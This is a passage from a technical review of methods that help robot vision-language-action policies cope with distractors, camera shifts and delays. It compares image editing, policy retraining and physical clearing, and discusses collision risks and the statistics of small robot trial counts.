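*Sensorimotor Alignment* (2026) compares three models that generate both video and robot actions. Task success had a correlation of 0.56 with SSIM and 0.47 with PSNR, and models with a worse FID tended to succeed more often. But with three models, a correlation would have to exceed 0.99 to be statistically significant, so the comparison is too small to show whether any of these metrics is usefully related to task success.

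Optimizing for an image-similarity score may not help either. *An Real-Sim-Real (RSR) Loop Framework for Generalizable Robotic Policy Transfer* (2025) describes adapting a simulator by using SSIM to compare its images with real ones. This didn't improve the robot's performance and seemed to make the adaptation less stable.

A more promising approach is to score images by how well the robot performs with them. *Embodied Image Quality Assessment for Robotic Intelligence* (2024) applies 25 kinds of distortion at five strengths to images from 100 episodes and labels their quality by the robot's task performance. These labels depend on the robot and policy that produced them, so a developer might need to collect new ones for each policy.

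### Limiting the added shift

The simplest precaution is to edit less, as BYOVLA does with its sensitivity probe. *Reimagination with Test-time Observation Interventions* selects objects with a world model instead. The model predicts the outcome of a familiar movement, and GPT-4o lists the objects that disappear or warp between the first and fifth predicted images. The software then paints out only those objects.

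The edit should therefore keep a spoon that often lay on the table during training and remove an unfamiliar kettle. This requires a world model trained in a similar setting, and the one in these experiments was trained on 500 runs in the same kitchen. An object unfamiliar to the world model may still be harmless to the policy.

Narrower mask margins also reduce the number of generated pixels, but they can leave a distractor's edges visible. Expanding a 30-by-30-pixel mask by 10 pixels on every side increases its area from 900 to 2,500 pixels.

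Repeating the probe after the edit could reveal a fill that disturbs the policy. BYOVLA does this for backgrounds but not for removed objects, where its usual object probe, blurring, would work badly. LaMa's fills are already smooth, so blurring one changes little and would give a low sensitivity score even if the fill were disturbing the policy. One could also fill the same hole in two different ways and compare the policy's actions. A large difference would show that the policy is sensitive to the fill, but two bad fills could still lead to the same wrong action.

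Colours and backgrounds from the training data should add less shift than random ones. But even after ROSO restored CLIPort's exact background colour, 39 of 100 runs with familiar objects failed, compared with 13 in the original scenes. The right colour is therefore not enough if the mask is inaccurate or the edit changes the objects' edges. Hancock and colleagues propose inserting real training backgrounds but haven't reported a test. Those backgrounds would also bring in shadows that may not match the new scene.

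### Editing only when a detector fires

With a detector for harmful shifts, the robot could leave familiar scenes unedited. Suppose one scene in five contains a harmful shift, and editing raises the success rate by 30 percentage points in those scenes but lowers it by 10 points in familiar ones. Editing every scene changes the average success rate by 0.2 × 30 − 0.8 × 10 = −2 points. If the detector flags 80% of the shifted scenes and 10% of the familiar ones, and the robot edits only flagged scenes, the change is 0.2 × 0.8 × 30 − 0.8 × 0.1 × 10 = +4 points. The benefit depends on few false alarms, because most scenes are familiar.

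Mahato and Ren studied a possible detector for OpenVLA, a simple classifier trained to recognize steps shortly before a failure from some of the policy's internal values. In failed episodes with the black rectangle, the best version ranked a step just before failure above an earlier step about 97% of the time (chance is 50%). This figure is probably optimistic because the tests reused the tasks and starting layouts from the classifier's training. When the image shifted from side to side instead, the figure fell to 69%.

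The same classifier gave frequent warnings in clean scenes. Mahato and Ren set the threshold at the 95th percentile of scores from clean runs and required two consecutive scores above it to trigger a warning. The best version still issued 3.3 warnings per clean episode, and other versions issued up to 6. Each warning lasted three steps, so the best version's warnings covered about 10 of the roughly 380 steps in an episode. These counts come from the same runs used to set the threshold, so new scenes could produce more warnings. Some warnings may have been justified, since OpenVLA failed in 43 of 100 clean episodes in the main test.

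Mahato and Ren tried responding to a warning by pausing, repeating the last action or ending the episode, but not by editing the image. A needless edit might do less harm than ending an episode. But if the edit lasted only three steps, the orange would vanish from the image and then reappear, which is unlikely to happen in the training data. Deciding once, at the start of the trial, whether to edit would avoid this, but it would require a detector that recognizes unfamiliar scenes rather than one that warns of approaching failures.

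Unsteady actions seem to be a poor trigger. Mahato and Ren also shifted each image slightly several times and measured how much OpenVLA's actions varied, but this score identified the steps before a failure no better than chance. Although BYOVLA's probe compares regions of one image rather than predicting when the robot will fail, the result is still a reason not to treat sensitivity as a general warning sign.

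The system also needs a useful way to respond when a detector flags a problem. *Reimagination with Test-time Observation Interventions* tests a method that rejects the world model's predictions whenever a scene and plan are too far from the model's training data. With unfamiliar objects on the table, the robot succeeded in none of ten trials with this method, two when it used the predictions unchanged, and seven when software edited the image first. Nobody appears to have published a similar comparison for a frozen policy with an image edit that a detector switches on and off.

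## Delay, moving scenes and obstacles that the edit hides

An edit has to be fast as well as accurate, because the policy can't use an edited image until the software finishes it. The delay matters little when only the arm moves. It matters more when other objects move, but the main shortcut for reducing it relies on a static scene.

### How long the edits take

On the graphics card that Hancock and colleagues used, Octo runs at 13 Hz, so it turns an image into actions in about 77 ms. In BYOVLA, GPT-4o takes up to 3 seconds on average to list the irrelevant objects. Segmenting, probing and inpainting the carrot scene take about 2 seconds more, in which Octo could process 26 images.

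The GPT-4o call and the probe run before the arm moves, so only segmenting and inpainting slow the robot during a trial. Hancock and colleagues don't report how long these repeated steps take. Repeating the probe after every three actions, which brought no gain in their static kitchen, could slow the robot far more. At 2 seconds per repeat, a trial of 60 actions would last 40 seconds longer. They expect repetition to help when people or objects move, but waiting also does the most harm in those scenes.

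CGVD takes longest on the first image, which it processes before the arm starts moving. Song and colleagues measured 4,914 ms for that image and 421 ms for each later step, compared with 317 ms per step for π0 alone. After the first image, the rate therefore falls from 3.2 to 2.4 steps per second, and the total time for 60 steps rises from 19 to 30 seconds. Song and colleagues call the overhead during execution negligible and write that CGVD maintains the policy's normal control rate, which doesn't match their measurements.

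A physical robot would probably need more than 421 ms per step, because a segmentation model would have to find the robot's outline in every image. A lightweight tracker could limit the added time. *PrimitiveVLA* (2026), a method that uses tracked masks to update a policy's input, reports tracking times of about 9 ms for a 256 × 256 pixel image and 30 ms for a 768 × 768 pixel image. Tracking and the rest of that method's run-time logic increase OpenVLA's time per step from about 500 to 540 ms.

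### What a delay costs

In a static scene, a delay only makes the task take longer. Wen, Xu and colleagues (2026) measured the effect of delay on moving targets in *VLALagBench* by adding controlled delays to simulated tasks. With targets moving at 0.1 m/s, a 100 ms delay lowered the success rate from 71.5% to 40.5% on one task and from 86.5% to 74.0% on another. CGVD also adds about 100 ms, but on top of the 317 ms that π0 already takes, so these figures don't directly predict the effect of CGVD's delay.

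Delays cause failures partly because the target moves on while the software is working. An arm that waits for each new action chunk also keeps stopping, which disrupts tasks that need continuous motion. Wen and colleagues measure the first effect as staleness, the average time between recording an image and carrying out an action based on it. If the arm carries out *H* actions from each chunk and the software takes *L* time steps to produce a chunk, the staleness is

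(*H* − 1)/2 + *L* time steps.

Suppose *H* is 5, each time step lasts 50 ms, and the policy needs 100 ms, so *L* is 2. The staleness is then 4 steps, or 200 ms, during which a target moving at 0.1 m/s covers 2 cm. Adding a 100 ms edit raises this distance to 3 cm, and adding a 2-second edit instead raises it to 22 cm.

The robot can avoid the pauses by carrying out earlier actions while the software prepares the next chunk. When the new chunk arrives, the robot skips the actions whose time has already passed. This works only if the chunk lasts longer than the delay. At 50 ms per action, the robot needs 40 actions to keep moving during a 2-second edit, so a policy that predicts 10 at a time would run out before the edit finished.

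### Reusing a clean background

CGVD saves time by storing a clean scene at the start of a trial and reusing it. If an orange lies on the counter in the carrot kitchen, the software covers it in every later image with the matching piece of the stored scene, then copies the live arm on top. The orange's mask always comes from the first image. Song and colleagues acknowledge that the stored scene no longer matches the real one if a distractor moves. Updating the masks continuously would help, but they consider it too slow at present for a robot that needs frequent new commands.

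The robot itself can easily break the assumption that the scene stays still. In *RoboPRO*, Li, Eret and colleagues (2026) tested three policies in cluttered simulated rooms, where the robot displaced objects it should have left alone in 27% to 37% of episodes. They deliberately placed objects in the arm's way, so the share would probably be lower in an ordinary scene. If the arm pushes the orange 5 cm to the left, the orange reappears in the policy's image, perhaps with one side missing where it still overlaps the covered area.

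A small camera movement also misaligns the stored scene. If the image shifts by 5 pixels, a thin crescent of orange may show on one side, depending on the mask's margin. Li and colleagues imitated vibration by randomly shifting each image by up to 5 pixels, and π0.5 performed no worse than without the shifts. Vibration that doesn't harm the policy when it uses unedited images might still expose the edges of objects that CGVD has covered. BYOVLA should work better with a moving camera because it finds and inpaints the objects again in each image.

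A new object on a bare part of the counter stays in the live image as a distractor. But if a person reaches across the place where the orange is, CGVD replaces part of the hand with clean counter in the image the policy receives.

A carrot in the gripper can disappear from the image in the same way while it passes over the orange because, as Song and colleagues describe the method, the software copies only the robot on top of the stored scene. π0 still did well with CGVD among 18 look-alikes, so these gaps can't usually have made the task fail.

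When the arm passes in front of a covered area, counter replaces the arm's edge if the robot's mask is too small, and some of the orange shows around the arm if the mask is too large. BYOVLA has no separate protection for the arm. When the arm comes close to the orange, the 10-pixel margin around the orange could cover part of the arm, and the inpainting network might spread the arm's colours into the hole.

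ARRO tracks the gripper and the task objects through every image instead of using a stored mask. In one example from Mirjalili and colleagues, the arm and a plush toy partly hid a doll for several images, and the doll's mask recovered once the view was clear. Task objects that appear later in a trial would still need a new call to the VLM. Mirjalili and colleagues also note that segmentation may be too slow for time-critical tasks.

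The software could improve a stored scene during a trial. *BeyondMasks* (2026), which evaluates methods for removing objects from video, points out that earlier or later images may show the background more clearly as the object or camera moves. If the arm pushed the orange aside, the software could replace LaMa's guess with an image of the real counter. CGVD keeps the initial guess throughout the trial.

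### Faster editors

Recent video editors may make stored scenes less necessary. *StreamErase* (Dong, Tu and colleagues, 2026) uses a diffusion model to remove objects from live video at 26 images per second on a single H200, a powerful data-centre graphics card. The earlier video methods it is compared with process 0.6 to 5.4 images per second. The model also learns to remove shadows and reflections, which LaMa tends to leave behind.

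Each edited image still arrives 0.87 seconds late. The output looks smooth because the model delivers images at a steady rate, but a target moving at 0.1 m/s travels almost 9 cm in that time. Even in a static kitchen, the edited image shows the arm where it was when the camera captured the image. Copying the live arm on top, as CGVD does, might correct the arm's position. StreamErase also needs a mask for each object, which adds segmentation time, and Dong and colleagues didn't test it on a robot. *LiveEdit* (2026) describes another editor for live video, which saves time by reusing computations from earlier images.

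Testing an edit in a moving scene requires a suitable comparison image. *World Models with Configurable Perception* (2026) describes software that adds up to eight moving objects resembling the target to recordings of a task. The recorded actions and the target's path stay the same, so each cluttered image has a clean counterpart from the same moment. The paper uses these pairs for world models, but a developer could also edit the cluttered image and compare the policy's actions on the clean, cluttered and edited versions. Nobody appears to have published a test of BYOVLA, CGVD or a similar edit with moving distractors.

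### Objects in the robot's way

An object irrelevant to the task can still block the arm. Hancock and colleagues exclude this case by assuming that distractors don't affect the path the robot has to take. CGVD doesn't check for it. If a bottle stood between the gripper and the carrot, either method could paint it out of the image, and the arm might then hit it.

Perfectly editing obstacles out of the image would make collisions more likely. In RoboPRO, Li and colleagues placed obstacles in the space the arm sweeps through during a standard demonstration. If an edit flawlessly removed them from the image, the policy would tend to follow the standard path and hit them.

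Policies collide often even when the obstacles are visible. Li and colleagues counted a collision when the robot moved an object by more than 1 cm, turned it by more than 0.1 radians (about 6°), or pressed on furniture with a sustained force above 10 newtons. The table shows percentages of episodes across 80 tasks. The cluttered scenes had 6 to 15 obstacles.

| Policy | Success, clean | Success, cluttered | Success without collision, cluttered | Collisions, clean | Collisions, cluttered |
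|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 70 | 61 | 48 | 12 | 32 |
| π0 | 60 | 47 | 33 | 15 | 45 |
| X-VLA | 50 | 40 | 28 | 9 | 39 |

About a fifth of π0.5's successes in clutter involved a collision. Hancock and colleagues report only success rates, as do Song and colleagues, so their results can't show whether the edits made collisions more common. Li and colleagues didn't test image edits.

An edit that hides obstacles adds more danger when the policy is better at avoiding them. Rasouli and colleagues conclude from the high collision rates they measured that policies lack effective obstacle avoidance. If so, removing an obstacle from the image would add little danger. But RoboPRO suggests that policies can learn some avoidance. On 12 of its tasks, π0.5 completed 15.8% of cluttered episodes without a collision after training only on demonstrations without obstacles, and 38.3% after training on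 the same number of demonstrations in which a motion planner steered around obstacles. Some of this gain may come from getting used to cluttered images, but some probably comes from learning to steer around obstacles, and an edit that hides them would undo that part of the gain.

Leaving the image unedited has risks too. Mirjalili and colleagues report that policies given unedited images sometimes moved abruptly and unpredictably in altered scenes. An edit could therefore make the arm steadier but also send it towards a bottle that the edit has hidden.

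*DIVA* (Feng, Sun and colleagues, 2026) proposes weakening irrelevant parts of the image instead of deleting them, because they may help a policy avoid obstacles. It multiplies the policy's internal representation of each image patch by a relevance score between 0 and 1. A bottle with a middling score remains in weaker form, but one with a score near zero still almost vanishes from the policy's input. DIVA also requires training the policy. It raised OpenVLA-OFT's task success score on LIBERO-Plus from 69.6 to 72.6, but that score doesn't measure collisions.

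### Checking plans against the removed objects

ReOI, the method in *Reimagination with Test-time Observation Interventions*, deals with hidden obstacles by putting the removed objects back before it checks for collisions. In the experiments, a robot arm moved a green pepper from a cutting board to a pan. A diffusion policy proposed several plans, a world model predicted the images that would follow from each, and GPT-4o used the predictions to choose a plan.

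Unfamiliar objects disrupted the predictions. In one example the world model erased a pressure cooker completely, and GPT-4o approved a plan that would have hit it. ReOI uses this kind of distortion to find the unfamiliar objects. GPT-4o picks them out from numbered regions of the image, and the software paints them out. ReOI then checks the plans in three steps:

1. Starting from the edited image, the world model predicts the outcome of each proposed plan.
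2. The software divides each predicted image into layers, such as the robot, the task objects and the background, and estimates their depth. It then draws the removed objects back in, with nearer layers covering farther ones.
3. GPT-4o examines four images from each plan, rejects plans with collisions and selects the best of the rest. If none is safe, it can call for human help.

The world model makes its predictions without the cooker, so the gripper may pass through the cooker in the finished images. This is physically impossible, but it reveals the collision.

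The experimenters ran ten trials per method, with objects such as a cardboard box, a kettle and a pressure cooker on the table.

| Method | Success rate | Collision rate |
|---|---|---|
| World model with unedited images | 0.20 | 0.40 |
| Trust region | 0.00 | 0.10 |
| ReOI | 0.70 | 0.10 |

The trust-region method, which rejects predictions for unfamiliar scenes and plans, had as few collisions as ReOI, but the robot never completed the task with it. Each method had ten trials, so the drop from four collisions to one is only weak evidence that ReOI is safer.

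ReOI also benefited from preparation for the test kitchen. The researchers fine-tuned the part of the world model that turns its predictions into images, using 80 recordings from that kitchen with distractors present. They also added a hint to GPT-4o's prompt to look only at objects on the white table. GPT-4o correctly rejected unsafe or unsuccessful plans 94% of the time and made the right overall choice 85% of the time. The corresponding figures for Llama 4 were 82% and 64%, so the choice of VLM matters.

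Four images per plan allow only a coarse check, because the arm could touch the cooker between two of them. A single camera view with estimated depth also gives only a rough idea of the gap between two objects. ReOI assumes that distractors stay still. The paper gives no run time, but each decision needs at least two calls to a VLM as well as the predictions, so the method would probably suit a robot that plans several seconds ahead better than one that needs new commands many times per second.

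Adding such a check to BYOVLA or CGVD would be difficult. In ReOI only the world model receives the edited image, so the policy can still use the original to propose a path around the cooker. In BYOVLA and CGVD the policy receives the edited image, and all of its plans may lead through the hidden object. The check could then stop the arm but not find a way around. OpenVLA wouldn't produce a second plan, because it always returns the same action for the same image. The software could instead leave in the image any objects near the arm's likely path, but this would expose the policy to the distraction that the edit was supposed to remove.

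## Editing the image compared with changing the policy or the scene

When a policy fails in a new kitchen, its owner can edit the image, change the policy or clear the counter. Editing the image is most useful when the owner can't do the other two. Hancock and colleagues designed BYOVLA to work without access to a policy's weights, so in principle it could run with a policy available only as an online service. Changing the policy takes more preparation but adds little or no delay once the robot is working. Moving an object takes time before the trial, but it also stops the arm from hitting that object.

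### Correcting signals inside the policy

In a typical VLA, a vision encoder turns each patch of the image into a token, which is a list of numbers. The rest of the network combines these tokens with the instruction and produces actions. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *VLA Models Are More Generalizable Than You Think*, argue that moving the camera mainly distorts the tokens and leaves the rest of the network able to do the task. Their smallest correction rescales and shifts each token *F*:

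*F̂* = (1 + γ) ⊙ *F* + β.

Here γ and β are lists of 2,048 learned numbers, and ⊙ multiplies two lists entry by entry. If an entry averages 2 with the old camera position and 4 with the new one, setting its γ to −0.5 restores the old average. The same 4,096 numbers apply to every patch of every image.

To train the correction, a person demonstrates each task once with the camera in its new position. On LIBERO tasks with new viewpoints, the correction raised π0.5's success rate from 48.5% to 87.1%. A larger correction, which adds 4.7 million weights to the vision encoder, reached 90.8%. A standard fine-tuning method that trains 467 million weights reached 90.3% from the same demonstrations.

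Training only 4,096 numbers still requires access to the whole model, because the software has to calculate how each number affects the final actions. Li and colleagues used a graphics card with 80 GB of memory. After training, the correction adds almost no delay.

The benefit was limited to viewpoint changes. π0.5 already succeeded in 93.5% to 96.2% of trials with changed lighting, textures or image noise, and the small correction altered these rates by at most 0.2 percentage points. Li and colleagues didn't test clutter. They also adapted π0.5 to a new viewpoint on a physical arm, using one demonstration for each of five tasks. They describe consistent success there but give no success rates.

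Their proof that such a correction can restore the policy establishes less than it seems to. It bounds the action error by the distance between the corrected token and the average token from the old viewpoint. Setting γ to −1 and β to that average makes the distance zero for every image, but the policy would then receive the same token whatever the camera recorded and could not use the image. The evidence for the method is therefore its measured success rates.

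*StableVLA* changes the projector, the part of the network that passes tokens from the vision encoder to the language model. Its new filter measures how strongly each pair of channels, the entries of the tokens, varies together across the image. From this, it calculates a gate between 0 and 1 that sets how much of one channel passes into the other. Random noise should vary independently of the objects in the scene, so the gates should suppress it. A second path without gates preserves the fine detail that the arm needs for precise movements.

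The printed formula doesn't quite match this explanation. It applies a sigmoid to the measured relationship, and the sigmoid of zero is 0.5, so an unrelated channel would pass at half strength. The derivation in the appendix subtracts a threshold before applying the sigmoid, which could bring the gate for an unrelated channel close to zero.

The developers trained a small policy with this filter and compared it with VLA-Adapter, a policy of the same design with an ordinary projector. On simulated LIBERO tasks with noise, blur, fog and similar corruptions, the average success rate was 79.1% with the filter and 58.5% without it. Both policies succeeded about 96% of the time on clean images. The phrase "without extra data" in the paper's title means that training used no corrupted images, but the developers still had to retrain the policy on its tasks with the new projector.

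On a physical robot, the experimenters smeared oil on the camera lens or put a plastic cover over it. Over four tasks, with ten trials per task and condition, the filtered policy succeeded in 39 of 80 trials, VLA-Adapter in 22 and π0.5 in 46. *StableVLA* correctly emphasises that its policy lost the least performance, but π0.5 started from a much higher success rate and still completed more trials. On this evidence, someone who already has π0.5 would have little reason to replace it. The tests also do not show whether the filter helps with an orange on the counter, which is a sharp, coherent object, unlike noise.

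Distracting token pruning, a method from January 2026, discards tokens inside the policy without changing its weights. It needs no inpainting, so it creates no painted patches. Song and colleagues object that features of the target and the distractors may already have mixed before the tokens are discarded. In a transformer, each token takes in information from other patches, so the carrot's token may contain information about the orange beside it. Discarding the orange's token would not remove that information, whereas CGVD removes the orange before the encoder receives the image. Pruning also requires access to the policy's internal values.

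### Training the policy to ignore irrelevant changes

A developer with a simulator can train the policy on pairs of scenes. *What to Ignore, What to React* (2026) describes PAIR-VLA, which does this during reinforcement learning. In some pairs, only the distractors or textures differ, and training pushes the policy towards the same actions in both scenes. In other pairs, the target object, such as a carrot, is in a different position, and training pushes the actions apart so that the policy doesn't learn to ignore the camera.

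In simulation, training on the pairs improved results by an average of 16.62% for π0.5 and 9.10% for OpenVLA compared with ordinary reinforcement learning. These figures don't show how much either policy improved over its original version. Training on pairs with different distractors and textures also helped under new lighting, which removing objects from the image would not do. But the developer needs the policy's weights and a simulation of the task that can score success.

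Yang, Finn and Sadigh (2025), in *Invariance Co-training for Robot Visual Generalization*, reduce the need for robot data by adding still images. Each set of images shows the same arrangement of robot and objects from different viewpoints, in different light or with different clutter. Training pulls the policy's internal representations of these images together and pushes those of different arrangements apart. For two different arrangements, the penalty is

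max(0, 0.5 − *d*²),

where *d* is the distance between their representations. A squared distance of 0.2 gives a penalty of 0.3, and the penalty disappears once the squared distance reaches 0.5.

Still images take little effort to produce because nobody has to demonstrate a task in them, and a graphics engine can generate many without simulating physics. Even so, Yang and colleagues collected 200 demonstrations per task, moving the cameras after every ten. They also took about 200 photographs of each of 50 real scenes. Success was about 40% higher on average than with ordinary imitation learning across changes in viewpoint, lighting and clutter, with 20 physical trials per method. They trained comparatively small policies, left VLAs to future work, and did not aim to handle unfamiliar task objects.

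Developers can also edit the training images. NICE, a method from November 2025, trains policies on scenes altered by inpainting. This requires no editing while the robot works, so the generator can be slow, and developers can discard bad edits before training. ARRO and Shadow edit images both in training and at run time.

Edited training images have their own risks. If software paints a bottle into the path of a recorded arm, the arm appears to pass through it, and the policy may learn to ignore bottles. Generators also have limits. Yang and colleagues trained one comparison policy on images from generative models, which supplied new viewpoints, lighting and distractors, but their own method, which used real still images, had a success rate more than 18% higher. The generator produced usable views for camera rotations of around 30° but failed at more extreme ones.

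### Moving the objects

*StageCraft* has the robot clear away harmful distractors before the policy starts. The VLM receives images from earlier episodes and whether each episode succeeded, then groups the episodes by which objects were present. It keeps the groups with the highest success rate. In a new scene, it finds the largest of these groups whose objects are all present, and the robot removes all other objects.

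Suppose the carrot task succeeded in every example episode with an empty counter or with only an orange, but failed when a donut was present. If the counter now holds an orange, a donut and a kettle, the robot leaves the orange and removes the donut. It also removes the kettle, because no successful example included one. SAM 3 locates the objects, calibrated cameras convert their positions into the robot's coordinates, and a separate motion planner moves the donut and kettle into a bin.

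The developers tested π0.5 and another VLA, SmolVLA, on three physical tasks with one to five distractors. They gave the VLM 10 example episodes and ran 15 new ones. Clearing the scene raised the success rate by an average of 40 percentage points, equivalent to six more successes in 15 episodes, and brought it close to the level without distractors.

With so few examples, a lucky episode can lead to a wrong decision. In a simulated test, a weak policy succeeded only 21% of the time with two distractors present. When the VLM's examples included a single success with those distractors, it classified them as harmless and left them on the table. More episodes give better estimates but create another problem, because the rule keeps only groups that exactly match the best success rate. If an empty counter gives 20 successes out of 20 and an orange gives 19, the robot removes the orange, although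 one failure is very weak evidence that the orange causes failures.

The grouping rule still worked better than an open-ended request. When the developers left out the rule and asked the VLM to remove as few distractors as possible, it removed a required cup in 12 of the 25 episodes they examined.

Moving an object leaves no painted patch in the image, but the scene may still differ from the training data. The collection bin was absent from the demonstrations, so it was itself a distractor. The VLM treated it as necessary because it appeared in every example.

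The VLM's reasoning and the clearing take about 200 seconds. In the CGVD example from the previous section, editing added about 11 seconds to a 60-step trial. Clearing the counter once would therefore take less time than editing the images of 19 or more trials, if nobody puts the objects back. If someone is at hand, the simplest remedy is to have them clear the counter, which would probably take a few seconds. But neither a person nor a robot can easily remove yellow tiles or evening sunlight.

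### Choosing a remedy

The table compares what each remedy needs, which changes its developers tested, and what it costs once the policy is ready.

| Remedy | Access to the policy | Preparation | Changes tested | Cost in use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BYOVLA, CGVD | Inputs and outputs | Segmentation and inpainting models; thresholds for BYOVLA | Distractors; backgrounds for BYOVLA | About 5 seconds at the start, then an edit for every image |
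| Homeward | Inputs and outputs | Old camera's calibration, one reference image, 3D model of the arm | Camera position | A redrawn view for every image |
| Token correction (Li and colleagues) | Weights | One new demonstration per task and a short training run | Camera position; almost no gain for lighting, texture or noise | Almost none |
| New projector (*StableVLA*) | Weights and architecture | Retraining on the task demonstrations | Noise, blur, weather effects, dirty lens | A slightly larger network |
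| Paired scenes (*What to Ignore, What to React*) | Weights | Reinforcement learning in a simulator | Distractors, texture, lighting, viewpoint, target position | None |
| Still images (Yang and colleagues) | Full training | 200 demonstrations per task and varied images | Viewpoint, lighting, distractors | None |
| Moving objects (*StageCraft*) | Inputs and outputs | Example episodes, calibrated cameras, a way to move objects | Distractors and obstructions | About 200 seconds before a trial |

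These remedies can't be ranked by their success rates, because the rates come from different tasks, policies and robots. BYOVLA and *StageCraft* both recovered about 40 percentage points, but BYOVLA was tested with Octo and five fixed distractors, while *StageCraft* was tested with newer policies and varied clutter. Li and colleagues compared their corrections only with other ways of training a policy, as did Yang and colleagues, so neither experiment includes a run-time image edit.

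Camera changes come closest to a common test, because three methods used π0.5 on LIBERO tasks. The larger token correction raised the success rate from 48.5% to 90.8%, AnyCamVLA from 69.9% to 94.5%, and Homeward from 76.5% to 95.1%. The unedited policy's success rate varied by up to 28 points across the tests, so the camera changes can't have been equally hard. Running all three methods on the same camera positions would show which works best in simulation.

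For now, the choice depends mostly on what the owner has. If the camera has been knocked out of place and its old position is known, putting it back requires no new demonstrations or image processing. If the camera has to stay in its new position, a token correction suits an owner who has the policy's weights and only a few tasks to demonstrate again. A robot with 40 tasks would need 40 new demonstrations, and probably another 40 after the next knock. View synthesis avoids the new demonstrations but needs calibration data and adds processing to every image.

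For clutter, editing the image makes most sense when the objects change often, have to stay where they are, and are out of the arm's path. It suits a toaster at the back of the counter, but a bottle in front of the carrot should be physically moved.

If a change will last for months, as new tiles will, retraining becomes more attractive because the owner only has to do it once. An edit could keep the robot working while someone collects the new demonstrations. After retraining, the owner should test whether the edit still helps, since a policy that has learned to cope with the tiles may do worse when the edit paints over them.

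## Testing an edit with repeated trials

A single success with an edit switched on is weak evidence that the edit helped. With five distractors on the counter, Octo delivered the carrot about one time in four without any edit. Results vary because the carrot starts in a slightly different place each time and Octo samples its actions at random, and each trial yields only a success or a failure. Separating an edit's effect from luck therefore takes many trials, and most tests on physical robots have used too few to detect anything but a very large effect.

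### What a count of successes shows

The usual model is the binomial distribution. It assumes that every trial has the same chance of success, *p*, and that no trial influences another. The probability of exactly *k* successes in *n* trials is then

P(*k*) = C(*n*, *k*) · *p*ᵏ · (1 − *p*)ⁿ⁻ᵏ,

where C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose which *k* trials succeed. Nobody knows the true *p*, but a 95% confidence interval gives a range of plausible values. If many people repeated the experiment and calculated such an interval each time, about 95% of their intervals would contain the true rate. One good formula for small samples is the Wilson interval. With *p̂* = *k*/*n* and *z* = 1.96, it is

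[*p̂* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z* · √(*p̂*(1 − *p̂*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)] / (1 + *z*²/*n*).

The interval for 20 successes in 30 trials is 64.8% ± 16.0 points, or about 49% to 81%, and for 8 in 30 it is about 14% to 44%. These counts match Octo's rates on the carrot task with and without BYOVLA, respectively. Hancock and colleagues describe the loss caused by the distractors as "40%", which almost certainly means percentage points. Undoing a relative loss of 40% would take a relative gain of 67%, and the largest gain they report is 40%.

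If the experimenters ran only their default of 15 trials in the bare kitchen, the 67% success rate there was 10 successes, and the interval widens to 42–85%.

The table shows how the interval narrows with more trials when the observed success rate is 60%.

| Trials per condition | Value of one outcome (points) | 95% interval (%) | Tests of this size |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 31–83 | ReOI; ARRO on a physical arm |
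| 15 | 6.7 | 36–80 | Most BYOVLA tests |
| 30 | 3.3 | 42–75 | BYOVLA with Octo and five distractors |
| 100 | 1 | 50–69 | ARRO in simulation |
| 200 | 0.5 | 53–67 | CGVD, in simulation |

OpenVLA succeeded in all 15 trials in the bare scene, but its true success rate could still be 80%. For a quick estimate of the uncertainty, Snyder, Hancock and colleagues (2025), in *Is Your Imitation Learning Policy Better than Mine?*, suggest a margin of ±1/√*n* around the observed success rate, where *n* is the number of trials. This works for at least 36 trials and success rates between 25% and 75%. With 100 trials, the margin is 10 percentage points.

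To decide whether the robot is good enough, an owner needs only the lower end of the range. A robot with a true success rate of 50% would reach 20 or more successes in 30 trials only 4.9% of the time, so 20 successes support a claim that the true rate is at least 50%, with 95% confidence. Vincent, Nishimura and colleagues (2024) use a slightly tighter version of this bound in *How Generalizable Is My Behavior Cloning Policy?* In one unfamiliar scene, their robot succeeded at pouring ice from a red cup into a sink in 38 of 50 trials. The lower bound for that scene is 64%, so a user who requires 60% could accept the policy there.

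### Comparing two success rates

Fisher's exact test checks whether chance could explain a gap between two conditions. For Octo with and without BYOVLA, it holds the totals of 28 successes and 32 failures fixed and calculates how often randomly splitting these outcomes between the two conditions would produce a gap at least as large as 20 successes against 8. This probability, called the *p*-value, is about 0.004. Researchers conventionally call a difference significant if the *p*-value is below 0.05, so this difference is significant.

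BYOVLA's gain with OpenVLA may well be real, but it is not statistically significant over 15 trials. A gain of 20 to 25 percentage points means three or four more successes. An increase from 9 to 12 successes gives a *p*-value of 0.43, and an increase from 9 to 13 gives 0.21.

Showing that BYOVLA's sensitivity probe is worth having also requires comparing the version with the probe directly to the version that edits everything. It isn't enough that only the version with the probe reached Octo's nominal rate. If that version succeeded in 20 of 30 trials, the other would have to succeed in at most 11 for the difference to be significant.

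ReOI succeeded in seven of ten trials, compared with two of ten for unedited images, which gives a *p*-value of 0.07. Barnard's test, an alternative that usually detects differences more readily in small samples, gives about 0.04. Whether the difference is significant therefore depends on the test, which is a good reason to choose the test before seeing the data. ReOI's advantage over the trust-region method, which had no successes, is clear on either test.

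The number of trials a comparison needs depends mainly on the size of the difference. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between true rates *p*₁ and *p*₂, each condition needs roughly

*n* = 7.85 · [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

trials. Telling 50% from 70% takes 7.85 × 0.46/0.04, or about 90 trials per method. Telling 27% from 67% takes only about 20, so BYOVLA's 30 trials with Octo were enough for an effect that large. If an edit truly raised OpenVLA's rate from 60% to 80%, a test with 15 trials per method would miss it more than three times in four.

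Halving the difference between two success rates roughly quadruples the number of trials needed to detect it. Snyder and Hancock's team tested Octo on the carrot task in the same kind of toy kitchen, with a 20% chance of two random distractors in each trial in one setting and a 40% chance in the other. Octo succeeded in 68 of 100 trials in the first setting and 59 of 100 in the second, and the team could not distinguish the two rates with any of their tests. They estimate that confirming a real gap of this size would take about 500 trials.

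The gap is small partly because most trials in both settings had no distractors. If *a* is Octo's success rate without distractors and *b* its rate with them, then

0.8*a* + 0.2*b* = 0.68 and 0.6*a* + 0.4*b* = 0.59,

which gives *a* = 77% and *b* = 32%. These are rough estimates, since luck could have moved the 9-point gap by 13 points either way. But if the loss really is 45 points, putting distractors in every trial of one condition and in none of the other would reveal it with about 15 to 20 trials each. A test of an edit should likewise put the distractors in every trial that is meant to measure their removal.

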